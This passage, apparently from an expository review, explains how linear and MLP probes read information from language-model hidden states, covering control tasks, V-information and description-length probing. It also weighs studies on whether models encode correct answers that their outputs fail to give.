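Like the cryptographic key, the weights are hard to classify as algorithm or data. The forward pass can't run without them, which suggests that they belong to the algorithm, but they also hold facts from training, so one could count them as data. The choice doesn't change what the agent algorithmically knows, because that depends on the algorithm and the data together.

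Language models don't fit the scheme perfectly, because in the logic one state gives one answer, while a language model usually samples. In the earlier example, the model answers "Sydney" 73% of the time and "Canberra" 27%. We can count the random numbers as part of the local state, and then the model knows the capital on some runs and not on others. Or we can require a minimum frequency of correct answers, but then someone has to choose that frequency. If the sampling rule always picks the highest-scoring option, the model never answers "Canberra".

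The result also depends on how the question is worded. The same model might answer "yes" to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" because that question contains the answer, just as the codebreaker's algorithm returned "Yes" when the question contained p. So we have to specify which wording stands for the statement φ. Models also sometimes give false answers, so their algorithm isn't sound, and the definition describes belief in Halpern and colleagues' sense. Soysal's condition applies to one statement at a time, so under it a model can know one fact and be wrong about another.

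A forward pass also has a fixed length, so a calculation that needs more steps doesn't fit into one pass. Halpern and colleagues would spread it over several successive states, as happens when a model writes out its working before answering. Each token it writes becomes part of its data for the next pass, so after 500 tokens the model may have algorithmic knowledge of a result that it didn't have after one. If Soysal's threshold ε is a number of tokens, whether the model knew the result at the start depends on how many tokens we allow.

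### Whose algorithm?

Implicit knowledge, algorithmic knowledge and V-information can disagree about the same hidden state because they assume different readers.

Implicit knowledge corresponds to Shannon information and ignores how much computation an agent would need to use it. It depends on which worlds the modeller includes. If Canberra is the capital in all of them, even an untrained network implicitly knows it, just as everyone implicitly knows the factors of N. For the 10,000 invented people, each possible list of coin tosses gives a different world. If the weights count as part of the local state, and training on different lists never produces the same weights, then each set of weights is compatible with only one list. The network therefore implicitly knows all 10,000 birthplaces, even if it gets every question about them wrong.

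Algorithmic knowledge is what the network can compute with its own forward pass and sampling. V-information keeps the network's state but replaces its algorithm with the best predictor from the observer's family V. Suppose that Sydney and Canberra are the only candidates for Australia's capital, and a reader without any input gives each a probability of one half. Her log loss on the correct answer is 1 bit. The network's output layer gives Canberra 27%, a loss of 1.89 bits, which is 0.89 bits worse than the reader's. A linear probe on the same hidden state gives Canberra 95%, a loss of 0.07 bits, which is 0.93 bits better than the reader's. The improvement from the output layer to the probe comes from replacing the network's own way of using the hidden state with the researcher's.

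The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network has algorithmic knowledge of the capital. The probe reads the state correctly, but it is the algorithm of the researcher, who chose the property, supplied the labels and fitted the probe. Halpern and colleagues' example of the two trivial programs is similar, because one of them gives the right answer but the agent doesn't know to use it. Unlike those programs, a good probe gives different answers for different states, so its answers depend on something in the network.

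A network can also have algorithmic knowledge that a probe misses. Suppose a hidden state in an early layer contains two independent fair bits, and the answer is their XOR. For linear probes, that state has zero V-information about the answer, but later layers may compute the XOR, allowing the network to answer correctly every time.

A researcher can make the two approaches agree by letting V contain only the rest of the network's own calculation. She then measures what the network does with its state, but this family breaks the rule of optional ignorance, so the result can be negative, as in the Canberra example. Training the network further changes its algorithm. If it then answers correctly, under Halpern and colleagues' definition the answer shows what the new algorithm computes, and the old one may have lacked that knowledge.

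## What does it show when a trained probe succeeds?

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and turns it into a probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a typical one, which separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Training and scoring such a probe takes five steps:

1. Run every labelled sentence through the network, leave the network's weights alone, and store the hidden state h at the last token.
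2. Start with some probe weights w and a constant b. For each sentence, compute the score s = w·h + b and the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that it is grammatical.
3. Adjust w and b until the average log loss plus a penalty α‖w‖² is as low as possible. The penalty keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the sample.
4. Repeat this for several values of α and keep the one that does best on a separate set of sentences.
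5. Measure how well the probe does on sentences that played no part in the earlier steps.

Suppose a hidden state had two numbers, 1 and 0.5, and training gave the probe the weights 2 and −1 and the constant 0.5. The score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the probe gives "grammatical" a probability of 88%. If that is the right label, the log loss is 0.18 bits. A probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters. If the property has several values, such as the 45 part-of-speech tags in a standard English corpus, the probe computes one score per value. A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) probe puts one or more layers of units between the hidden state and the scores, so it can compute functions such as XOR that a weighted sum can't.

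Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy, the share of new examples on which its most probable answer is right. The probe's average log loss on the same examples estimates the V-entropy of the label given the hidden state, where V is the set of all probes of the same shape. Hewitt and colleagues therefore treat probing as a way to estimate V-information.

### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

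Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that can tell which word a hidden state came from can learn from the labels that "the" is a determiner, even if the network doesn't use that category. Since different inputs produce different hidden states, a powerful enough probe with enough labels could learn any task from those states.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to test whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the network learned or what the probe itself learned. Their *control task* assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. The tags are drawn after the network is trained, so the network can't have learned them. The probe has to learn them from the labels and needs the hidden state only to identify the word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on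 the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that computes its hidden states from an embedding layer and two further layers:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

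The large MLP has about a million parameters, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe. It is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, and it learns the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, was the most popular way to regularize such probes, but it left the selectivity at 4.1. In a second task, where the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, the large MLP was more accurate on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

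Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, slightly less than on the first. It scored 96.3% on an untrained network on top of ELMo's embeddings, so accuracy alone showed almost no benefit from training the second layer. But selectivity was 31.4 for the second layer, 26.0 for the first and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe that still does well there must rely more on what the network has computed about the sentence.

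### The argument for the strongest probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* gave the opposite advice a year later. If the purpose of a probe is to estimate Shannon's mutual information between hidden state and label, the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate, however large it is. This is because a probe's average log loss is the true remaining uncertainty plus a penalty for imperfect predictions. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and reading the answer from the network.

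*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* also criticises control tasks directly. The ideal program for a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language includes having memorised its words. Hewitt and Liang had reported that their MLP probe often mistook singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals, and that their linear probe did so less. They guessed that the MLP was combining clues that the network keeps separate. The paper argues that such mistakes are a reason to use a better probe.

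The hidden states have the same Shannon information as the sentence, so the paper accepts that a perfect probe would give insight only into the language. Its experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. For each of eleven languages, 50 MLPs were trained on the hidden states of multilingual BERT, and the best was compared with the best probe on fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. For part of speech, BERT did better in only five languages. In Finnish it was 0.06 bits worse, even though a state that determines the word can't contain less information than the word alone, because the probes had too little data to find the best rule. On grammatical relations between words, BERT's largest lead over fastText was 0.55 bits in English, 12% of the label's entropy. The paper ends by calling for a rigorous definition of how *easily* one can extract information,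 and notes that Xu and colleagues may already have provided one.

Another objection is that selectivity reflects the hidden state as well as the probe, because control accuracy changes with the network. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) moved its probes from a trained model to one with random weights, their accuracy on the random tags fell substantially. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned the random tags with 75.7% accuracy on the untrained network, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. The hidden state affects selectivity mainly through how easily this kind of probe can identify the current word from it.

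### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept the powerful probe but charged for the work it needs. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and the tags, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. In the *online code*, they first agree on a type of probe, a training method and a random seed. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without any prediction, at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits each. Both then train the same probe on these tags. Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next 0.1%, where a tag with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. They retrain on everything sent so far, and the blocks roughly double in size until Bob has all 950,000 tags. The length of the code is

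t₁ log₂ K + the log loss on each later block, under a probe trained on all the earlier ones

where t₁ is the number of tags in the first block and K is the number of possible tags. If the probe needs many examples to find the rule, the early blocks are expensive. V-information ignores this cost. The code length is also an upper limit on the K^t of the tags given the hidden states, if one adds the length of the agreed recipe and t is long enough to repeat the training.

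Voita and Titov applied minimum description length probing to ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Encoding the labels would take about 5,200 kilobits if all 45 part-of-speech tags were given equal probability.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Code length in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
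| Second | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take almost twice as many bits to encode. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight cases, but their code length was never shorter. A second version of the method, which directly includes the probe's weights in the code length, gave similar lengths. It also removed units the probe didn't need, and on the first layer it left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

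Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger corpus, probes on ELMo's first layer tagged 97.8% of words correctly, and 95.7% when Voita and Titov replaced all weights above the embeddings with random ones. The codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long, respectively. With the embeddings alone, the code was 462 kilobits long, so even random weights helped by mixing in some of the surrounding words.

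### Two sides, two families

V-information turns the dispute over simple and powerful probes into a choice of V. Those who want a linear probe take V to be the set of weighted sums. Those who want the strongest possible probe let V grow towards the set of all functions, where V-information equals Shannon information and every layer scores the same. Hewitt and colleagues call V a "hypothesis" about how a network encodes a property. They reply to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that BERT makes information easier to use, as decryption does. They think probing shouldn't try to estimate mutual information, because it doesn't count this benefit. Other researchers take positions in between, either reporting results for several families of increasing power or building the family from the network's own weights.

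Once V is fixed, it no longer makes much sense to ask whether the probe learned the task or read the answer from the network. If a linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right, a weighted sum of the layer's activations can often identify the word. To measure what a layer offers beyond the word, a researcher can also give the probe the word's embedding and see how much the layer adds. This added amount is conditional V-information.

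Hewitt and colleagues compared the two ELMo layers that selectivity and accuracy had ranked differently. After subtracting what the embeddings alone give, they found 0.20 bits about part of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. When the probe also received the embedding, the first layer added 0.22 bits and the second 0.20. So about half of the first layer's lead came from information about the word itself, which fits Hewitt and Liang's suspicion, but a small lead remained. The lead stayed larger for grammatical relations, at 1.00 bits to 0.87.

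Description length still depends on the choice of family, since the sender and receiver have to agree on a type of probe before they start. Voita and Titov's results barely changed between MLPs of different sizes, but those are similar kinds of probe. V-information also doesn't show whether a researcher has enough data to find the best rule in V, and with a large MLP she often doesn't have enough.

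### Controls in current use

Control tasks are still common. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses them for linear probes on two Pythia models, and extends them to properties with numerical values by drawing a random target for each word sequence. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), says that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is too strong. Random tags test how well a probe can memorise, but a probe can also succeed without memorising much, by using regularities that are plain in the text, so researchers now add other controls.

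A shuffled-label control mixes up the training labels between examples and trains the probe again. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's random tags, shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to new examples, so even a powerful probe should score near chance. A higher score points to a fault in the experiment, such as the same example appearing in both training and test data. The shuffling has to preserve any other clues to the label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied small networks that follow a sequence step by step, where position alone allows some correct guesses, so it swapped whole label sequences between examples to preserve that clue. On a bracket-matching task, the control probes scored 24%, the rate achievable from position alone, and the real probes scored 100%.

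*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from failed states. Some positions in the text had higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well by working out the position. As a control, the paper shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between states and labels. It scored probes by the chance that a successful state ranks above a failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

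A classifier that never sees the network can show how well the words alone predict the label. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), probes classified descriptions into ten emotions. The best probe, on layer 11, was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 10.6% with shuffled labels. But a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 54.6%, and a probe on the token embeddings reached 54.5%. Layer 11 therefore improved on these two baselines by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 54 over guessing. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared its probes for unsafe prompts with the best of four text-only baselines, which used words, word pairs, short runs of characters and prompt length.

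**Untrained networks.** A network with random weights still combines the words of a sentence, and the embeddings already contain some structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore randomised a language model's layers 100 times while keeping its embeddings, trained probes on every copy, and tested whether the trained model stood out from the spread of results. By the final layers, it stood out by about 25 standard deviations on a task testing whether a model represents space. The paper argues that comparing a probe with random guessing instead mixes up what the model computes with what was already in its input.

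**Held-out structures.** The test examples should differ from the training examples in whatever the probe might memorise. For example, a probe trained to distinguish singular from plural nouns may classify "keys" correctly only because it memorised that word in training. Keeping all prompts about keys out of the training set prevents this, so the probe has to use something that plural nouns share.

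### Several controls at once

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied all of these to Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. In one task, the probe had to say whether the subject of a prompt was singular or plural. The task used 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" and not "is". The researchers divided the prompts into five parts, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part. All prompts with the same subject noun went into the same part.

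After 512 of 143,000 training steps, a linear probe on the last hidden state of Pythia-6.9B identified the subject's number with 93% accuracy. The model's own output layer preferred the correct verb only half the time, which is chance. The same kind of probe reached 60% on the untrained network. With a second way of fitting the probe, controls that used only the words of the prompt, or random numbers in place of hidden states, stayed near chance. Shuffled labels gave less than 56%. Training had therefore made the subject's number available to a linear probe within the first 512 steps, and neither the words of the prompt nor the fitting procedure can account for the probe's accuracy.

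The same controls undermined other results in the study. For prompts such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84? Answer:", the fully trained model preferred the right number 63% of the time and the probe reached 100%. A probe on the untrained network already reached 86%, so the gap between the trained model and its probe is weak evidence that the model has knowledge it doesn't express. He and colleagues had kept each pair of numbers in one part of the data, but single numbers recurred in other pairs. The probe could therefore learn roughly how large each number is from the labels and compare the two by itself. They conclude that these figures don't show that the model encodes the comparison. The probe on the untrained network reached 92.8% on another task, in which the model had to work out who receives an object in a short story about two people.

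Another test in the study shows how much a probe's accuracy can depend on what is held out. He and colleagues probed the output layer, which has one list of numbers per token, for 35 categories of words, such as animals. "Dog" and "dog" are separate tokens. When such variants could be split between the training and test data, the typical category reached an accuracy of 87% at the end of training in the smallest of the Pythia models they studied. When all variants of a word stayed together, it reached 84%, and one category, nouns for relations, dropped to 50%, which is chance here. That category had only 24 tokens from 14 words, and the probe's earlier success on it had come entirely from recognising variants.

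### Information that nobody uses

The result for subject number is about as much as a probe can establish. On prompts of this kind, the hidden state contains information that training put there and that a linear probe can use. A different family of probes or a different set of prompts could give another figure, and the result does not show that any later part of the network uses the information.

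A probe can succeed even when the network does not use the property it predicts. Hewitt and Liang's control task assigns each word a random tag. They invented the tags after ELMo had finished training, so no part of ELMo can depend on them, yet a linear probe on its first layer predicts them correctly 71% of the time. The probe gets the tag from the word's identity, which ELMo may well use. Probes also predict part of speech correctly for 95.7% of words from the hidden states of a copy of ELMo with random weights, whose layers were never trained to use part of speech.

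To find out whether a network uses the information a probe reads, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the output changes. One such change is to remove the single direction the probe has found. *Refit the Probe* argues that this does not test whether the network needs the information, since the network may also hold it elsewhere in the same state.

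## Do language models encode answers that they fail to give?

Early in Pythia's training, a probe trained by He and colleagues could tell singular subjects from plural ones while the model's output layer was still choosing verbs at chance. Similarly, a model might encode the answer to a factual question in a hidden state but still answer wrongly. A model has *hidden knowledge* when a decoder reading its internal states recovers measurably more than its outputs reveal. Single answers are a poor measure of hidden knowledge because they vary with the sampling and the wording of the question.

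### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how well a model can rank answers. For the question "What is the capital of France?", they consider all plausible answers, some correct ("Paris", "the city of Paris") and some incorrect ("London", "New York"). A *scoring function* uses the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge, relative to that function, is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that the function puts in the right order:

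K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

If a question has several wordings, K is the average over them. Random scores would give a K of about one half, and K = 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

*External* scoring functions can use only the model's token probabilities, while *internal* ones can also use its hidden states. By the definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function has a higher average K than every external function, by enough to rule out chance.

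Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked whom a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one from the dataset if it was missing, which happened 64% of the time. A larger language model judged which answers were correct, and a check of 1,080 verdicts by hand put its accuracy above 99%. They used three external scorers:

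- the probability that the model generates the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities;
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length;
- *P(True)*, for which the model reads the question with a proposed answer and chooses between "A" (correct) and "B" (incorrect). The score is the probability of "A" when only these two letters are allowed.

The internal scorer was a linear probe on the hidden state that the model computes after reading the question and a candidate answer. For each of 2,000 other questions that the model answered correctly, the training data paired the model's answer with a wrong one. This was meant to teach the probe to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, rather than questions the model can answer from those it can't.

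The probe had a higher average K than all three external scorers for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external scorer's, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best of the three, so the models were better at judging a proposed answer than at producing one.

For example, Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

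| Candidate | Probability of generating it | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

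Two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs, and only the probe ranks the correct candidate higher in all eight. K measures only this ordering, however, and the probe gives every candidate a probability below one half, so a cutoff of one half would reject all six.

The definition compares the probe with every external function, but the study tested only three. If the definition is taken literally, no probe could pass. Hu, Koyejo and Potts showed that different prompts lead to different output probabilities, so an external function with unlimited computing power could work out from the probabilities which question and answer the model had read, and then calculate whatever the probe calculates. Hidden knowledge is therefore always relative to a limited set of external functions, and the study's set of three is small. The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the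 external scorers had no training. To save computation, the study also used one wording per question, although the definition averages over wordings. But Gekhman and colleagues tried only one kind of internal scorer, and a better one could widen the gap.

### Answers ranked first but never sampled

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In some of these cases, the probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one once the researchers added it to the list. The paper's introduction reports that this happened for 9% of all questions. The results section reports 7.2%, counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

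The probe is unlikely to have done this by luck. For the questions about spouses, the three models together produced about 315,000 candidate answers, or more than 200 per question. A random scorer would rarely put the correct answer first among so many. The probe also cannot simply have learned to prefer answers that the model is likely to generate, because the model was very unlikely to generate these.

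Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose an answer. The models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they took the most probable token at each step. Accuracy rose to 23.7% when the probe chose the sample it scored highest out of the 1,000, and would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples. The samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, so for about a fifth of all questions the probe chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the models may have guessed some of these correct answers rather than known them.

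### One misplaced threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-0.6B the premises of a logical argument and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did. The other half differed from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning, such as an added negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50% and its answers gave no information about which conclusions followed.

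A linear probe on layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an *AUC* (area under the curve) of 0.964. AUC is the chance that a valid conclusion outscores an invalid one, and guessing gives 0.5. Villuri and colleagues tested the probe only on argument structures that were not in its training data. But the readout margin, here the output layer's score for YES minus its score for NO, already had an AUC of 0.887. The output layer usually scored valid conclusions above invalid ones, but the model always answered YES because every margin was positive.

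Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one a margin of 2.4. The model says YES to both. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold of about 2.93, and subtracting it leaves margins of 0.57 and −0.53, which makes both answers correct. The subtraction also raises the V-information. If the reader must use the model's own probabilities, her average loss on these two conclusions is 1.82 bits. She would lose only 1 bit by guessing, so the information is −0.82 bits. If she subtracts the threshold first, her loss falls to 0.66 bits and the information rises to 0.34 bits.

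Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on 29 of the 30 argument structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. They got the same result without labels by placing the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Including four worked examples in the prompt gave 81.4%, mostly by shifting the mean margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. Letting the model reason at length before answering gave 90.2%, so reasoning probably does more than correct the threshold.

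They then varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models, in 120 combinations. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the AUC of the margin changed much less. The other 30 used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, and the margins of larger models sometimes reversed. For example, Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which means that its margin ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Changing the decision threshold cannot correct this.

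Qwen3-0.6B already output YES nearly every time before it was trained on human preferences, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so that training does not seem to be the cause of the constant YES.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three cases:

- *Miscalibrated*: the margin ranks the cases well, but the threshold is in the wrong place. Changing one number repairs the answers.
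- *Concealed*: a probe ranks the cases well, but the margin doesn't. Recovering the answer requires the hidden states.
- *Absent*: neither ranks the cases well, so a linear probe finds nothing to recover.

Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated on the logic task. The difference of 0.076 between the AUCs of probe and margin is the concealed part, and it was much smaller in larger models:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
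|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. The concealed part at 8B is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.019. A little may still remain, since a probe trained on other argument structures was right on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model got wrong.

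Some of the probe's success on the logic task came from the plausibility of the conclusion alone. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817. They therefore built a second task without this clue, in which an ant moves step by step on a grid and the model must say whether a proposed final position is correct. Every wrong position was the right one for some other path, so a probe could not succeed by looking at the position alone. For paths of four to six steps, Qwen3-0.6B's margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which is close to the absent case. For paths of two or three steps, the AUCs were 0.587 and 0.704, so the probe did better than the margin, although neither did well.

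### How far does this explain the 2025 gap?

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. They cite the 40% gap but did not repeat the experiment on factual questions, and a misplaced threshold can't account for the gap. K depends only on how answers to the same question are ranked, so adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change it, even if the constant differs between questions. P(True) always rises with the margin between "A" and "B", so both rank answers the same way. Gekhman and colleagues had therefore already compared the probe with a readout margin, and they still found a 57% gap for Gemma.

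The labels are a more serious concern. P(True) uses the letters "A" and "B" as labels, and Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary symbols can make the margin's ranking worse. The margins in the 2025 study can't have reversed completely, since P(True) beat the other external scorers every time. But with words such as "correct" and "incorrect" as labels, or an average over both orders, P(True) might have come closer to the probe's performance.

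Surface cues could also account for some of the gap, because they differ between answers to the same question and so can change K. In most studies of this kind, the model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues had models write logical conclusions and compared probes with ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness. When they labelled answers by matching keywords, the ten features reached an AUC of 0.870 and the probes 0.856. With more careful labels, the features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818 for Qwen3-4B. Wrong answers were often fragments, so they were easy to recognise from their form.

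*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows that surface features can match a probe's success at picking correct answers, even among answers to the same question. The probe chose among four sampled answers to each question. For the 39 questions with both correct and incorrect answers, it picked a correct one 34 times, where random choice would average 23. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, picked a correct one 35 times. Most of the 39 questions had an answer so badly formed that a program couldn't read a result from it, and avoiding that answer was often enough to pick a correct one. On a second set of answers, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions and the surface selector on 24, too small a difference to show that the probe was better.

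Gekhman and colleagues' training data could have taught their probe such cues. The correct examples were the model's answers that exactly matched the dataset's text. The wrong examples were sampled at a high *temperature*, a setting that makes improbable tokens more common and can produce odd text. The correct answer that the researchers later added to the list was also in the dataset's form. A probe that learned to prefer tidy names in that form would have had an advantage over the external scorers, and the study includes no scorer that uses only the text.

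But surface cues probably can't explain the whole gap. The answers were short names, which offer fewer clues than a page of reasoning. Many of the wrong candidates were ordinary names too, like "BMW" in the Volvo example, and a preference for tidy text wouldn't put the correct spouse above 200 others very often. Settling the question would require training a scorer on the text alone and running it on the same candidates.

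### Who promised to leave?

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, looked for a similar gap in grammar. Mary is the one who is to leave in "John told Mary to leave", but John is in "John promised Mary to leave". A model that always picks the nearest name gets only the first kind of sentence right. They tested seven models on 48 such sentences, split equally among English, Chinese and German, and measured accuracy in three ways. They prompted each model for an answer and averaged the results over two question formats. They applied the model's output layer directly to the hidden states of each layer and reported the best layer. They also trained linear probes and reported the best one across all layers and five choices of input.

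| Model | Answers | Output layer | Probe | Probe on "promise" sentences: other sentences with the same verb allowed in training / not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 59.4% | 70.8% | 93.8% | 91.7% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B instruct | 51.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 90.3% / 47.2% |
| Qwen3-14B instruct | 79.2% | 79.2% | 100% | 98.6% / 97.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 57.3% | 68.8% | 81.2% | 91.7% / 25.0% |
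| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 51.0% | 58.3% | 62.5% | 62.5% / 8.3% |
| Gemma-4 E4B base | 56.2% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 61.1% / 15.3% |
| Gemma-4 E4B instruct | 46.9% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% / 30.6% |

For every model, the probe was at least as accurate as the output layer, which was at least as accurate as the answers. This order is partly due to the method, since the accuracies for the output layer and the probe are the best from many layers, and the probe's is also the best from five inputs. With 48 sentences, picking the best result can add several points by chance. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and tested the probes again on verbs missing from the training data. The last column shows the results.

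On sentences like the one with "promised", the probes for the six smaller models fell to 50% or below. They had learned from the labels which verbs behave like "promise", and probably defaulted to the more common pattern when the verb was new. Qwen3-0.6B instruct had the widest gap in the study, on these sentences in the question-answering format, where its answers scored 25.0% and its probe 90.3%. But the probe scored 47.2% when the verb was new, so this gap is poor evidence that the model encodes who is to leave.

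The probe for Qwen3-14B passed the test with new verbs, so that model seems to encode the relation. But its answers depended heavily on how the researchers obtained them. It was right on 58.3% of the "promise" sentences when it had to choose the better paraphrase, on 93.8% and 95.8% in two forced-choice formats that averaged over both orders of the options, and on only 50.0% with another scoring method. Lu and colleagues report that option order doesn't explain the gap between the probe's results and the model's answers. That holds for Qwen3-0.6B instruct, whose answers stayed near chance, but the averaged formats remove most of the gap for the 14B model.

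Lu and colleagues also tried to make Qwen3-0.6B instruct use what the probe had found. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states corrected none of the wrong answers at any strength. Replacing hidden states with those from another sentence helped, most strongly ten layers after the layer where the probe worked best. In two models without instruction training, the replacement worked best at or near the probe's own layer. A probe can therefore read information in a form that the later layers don't use.

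### Larger and newer models

The 2025 study tested no models larger than 9 billion parameters because of the cost. Its method needs hidden states, which outside researchers can't get for closed models such as GPT-5, so most later evidence on the largest models comes from their answers alone.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has information about its own success that other models lack. They trained probes on the hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B would answer it correctly. Probes trained on a different model's hidden states usually did about as well. One reason is that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. When they scored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a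 model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Tests with the larger Qwen3-32B showed the same overall trends.

This supports the idea that hidden states contain something specific to a model's own memory for facts, but it is a weaker result than the 2025 one. A probe that predicts failure may only be detecting uncertainty, even if the hidden states contain no trace of the correct answer. For this reason, Gekhman and colleagues compared different answers to the same question.

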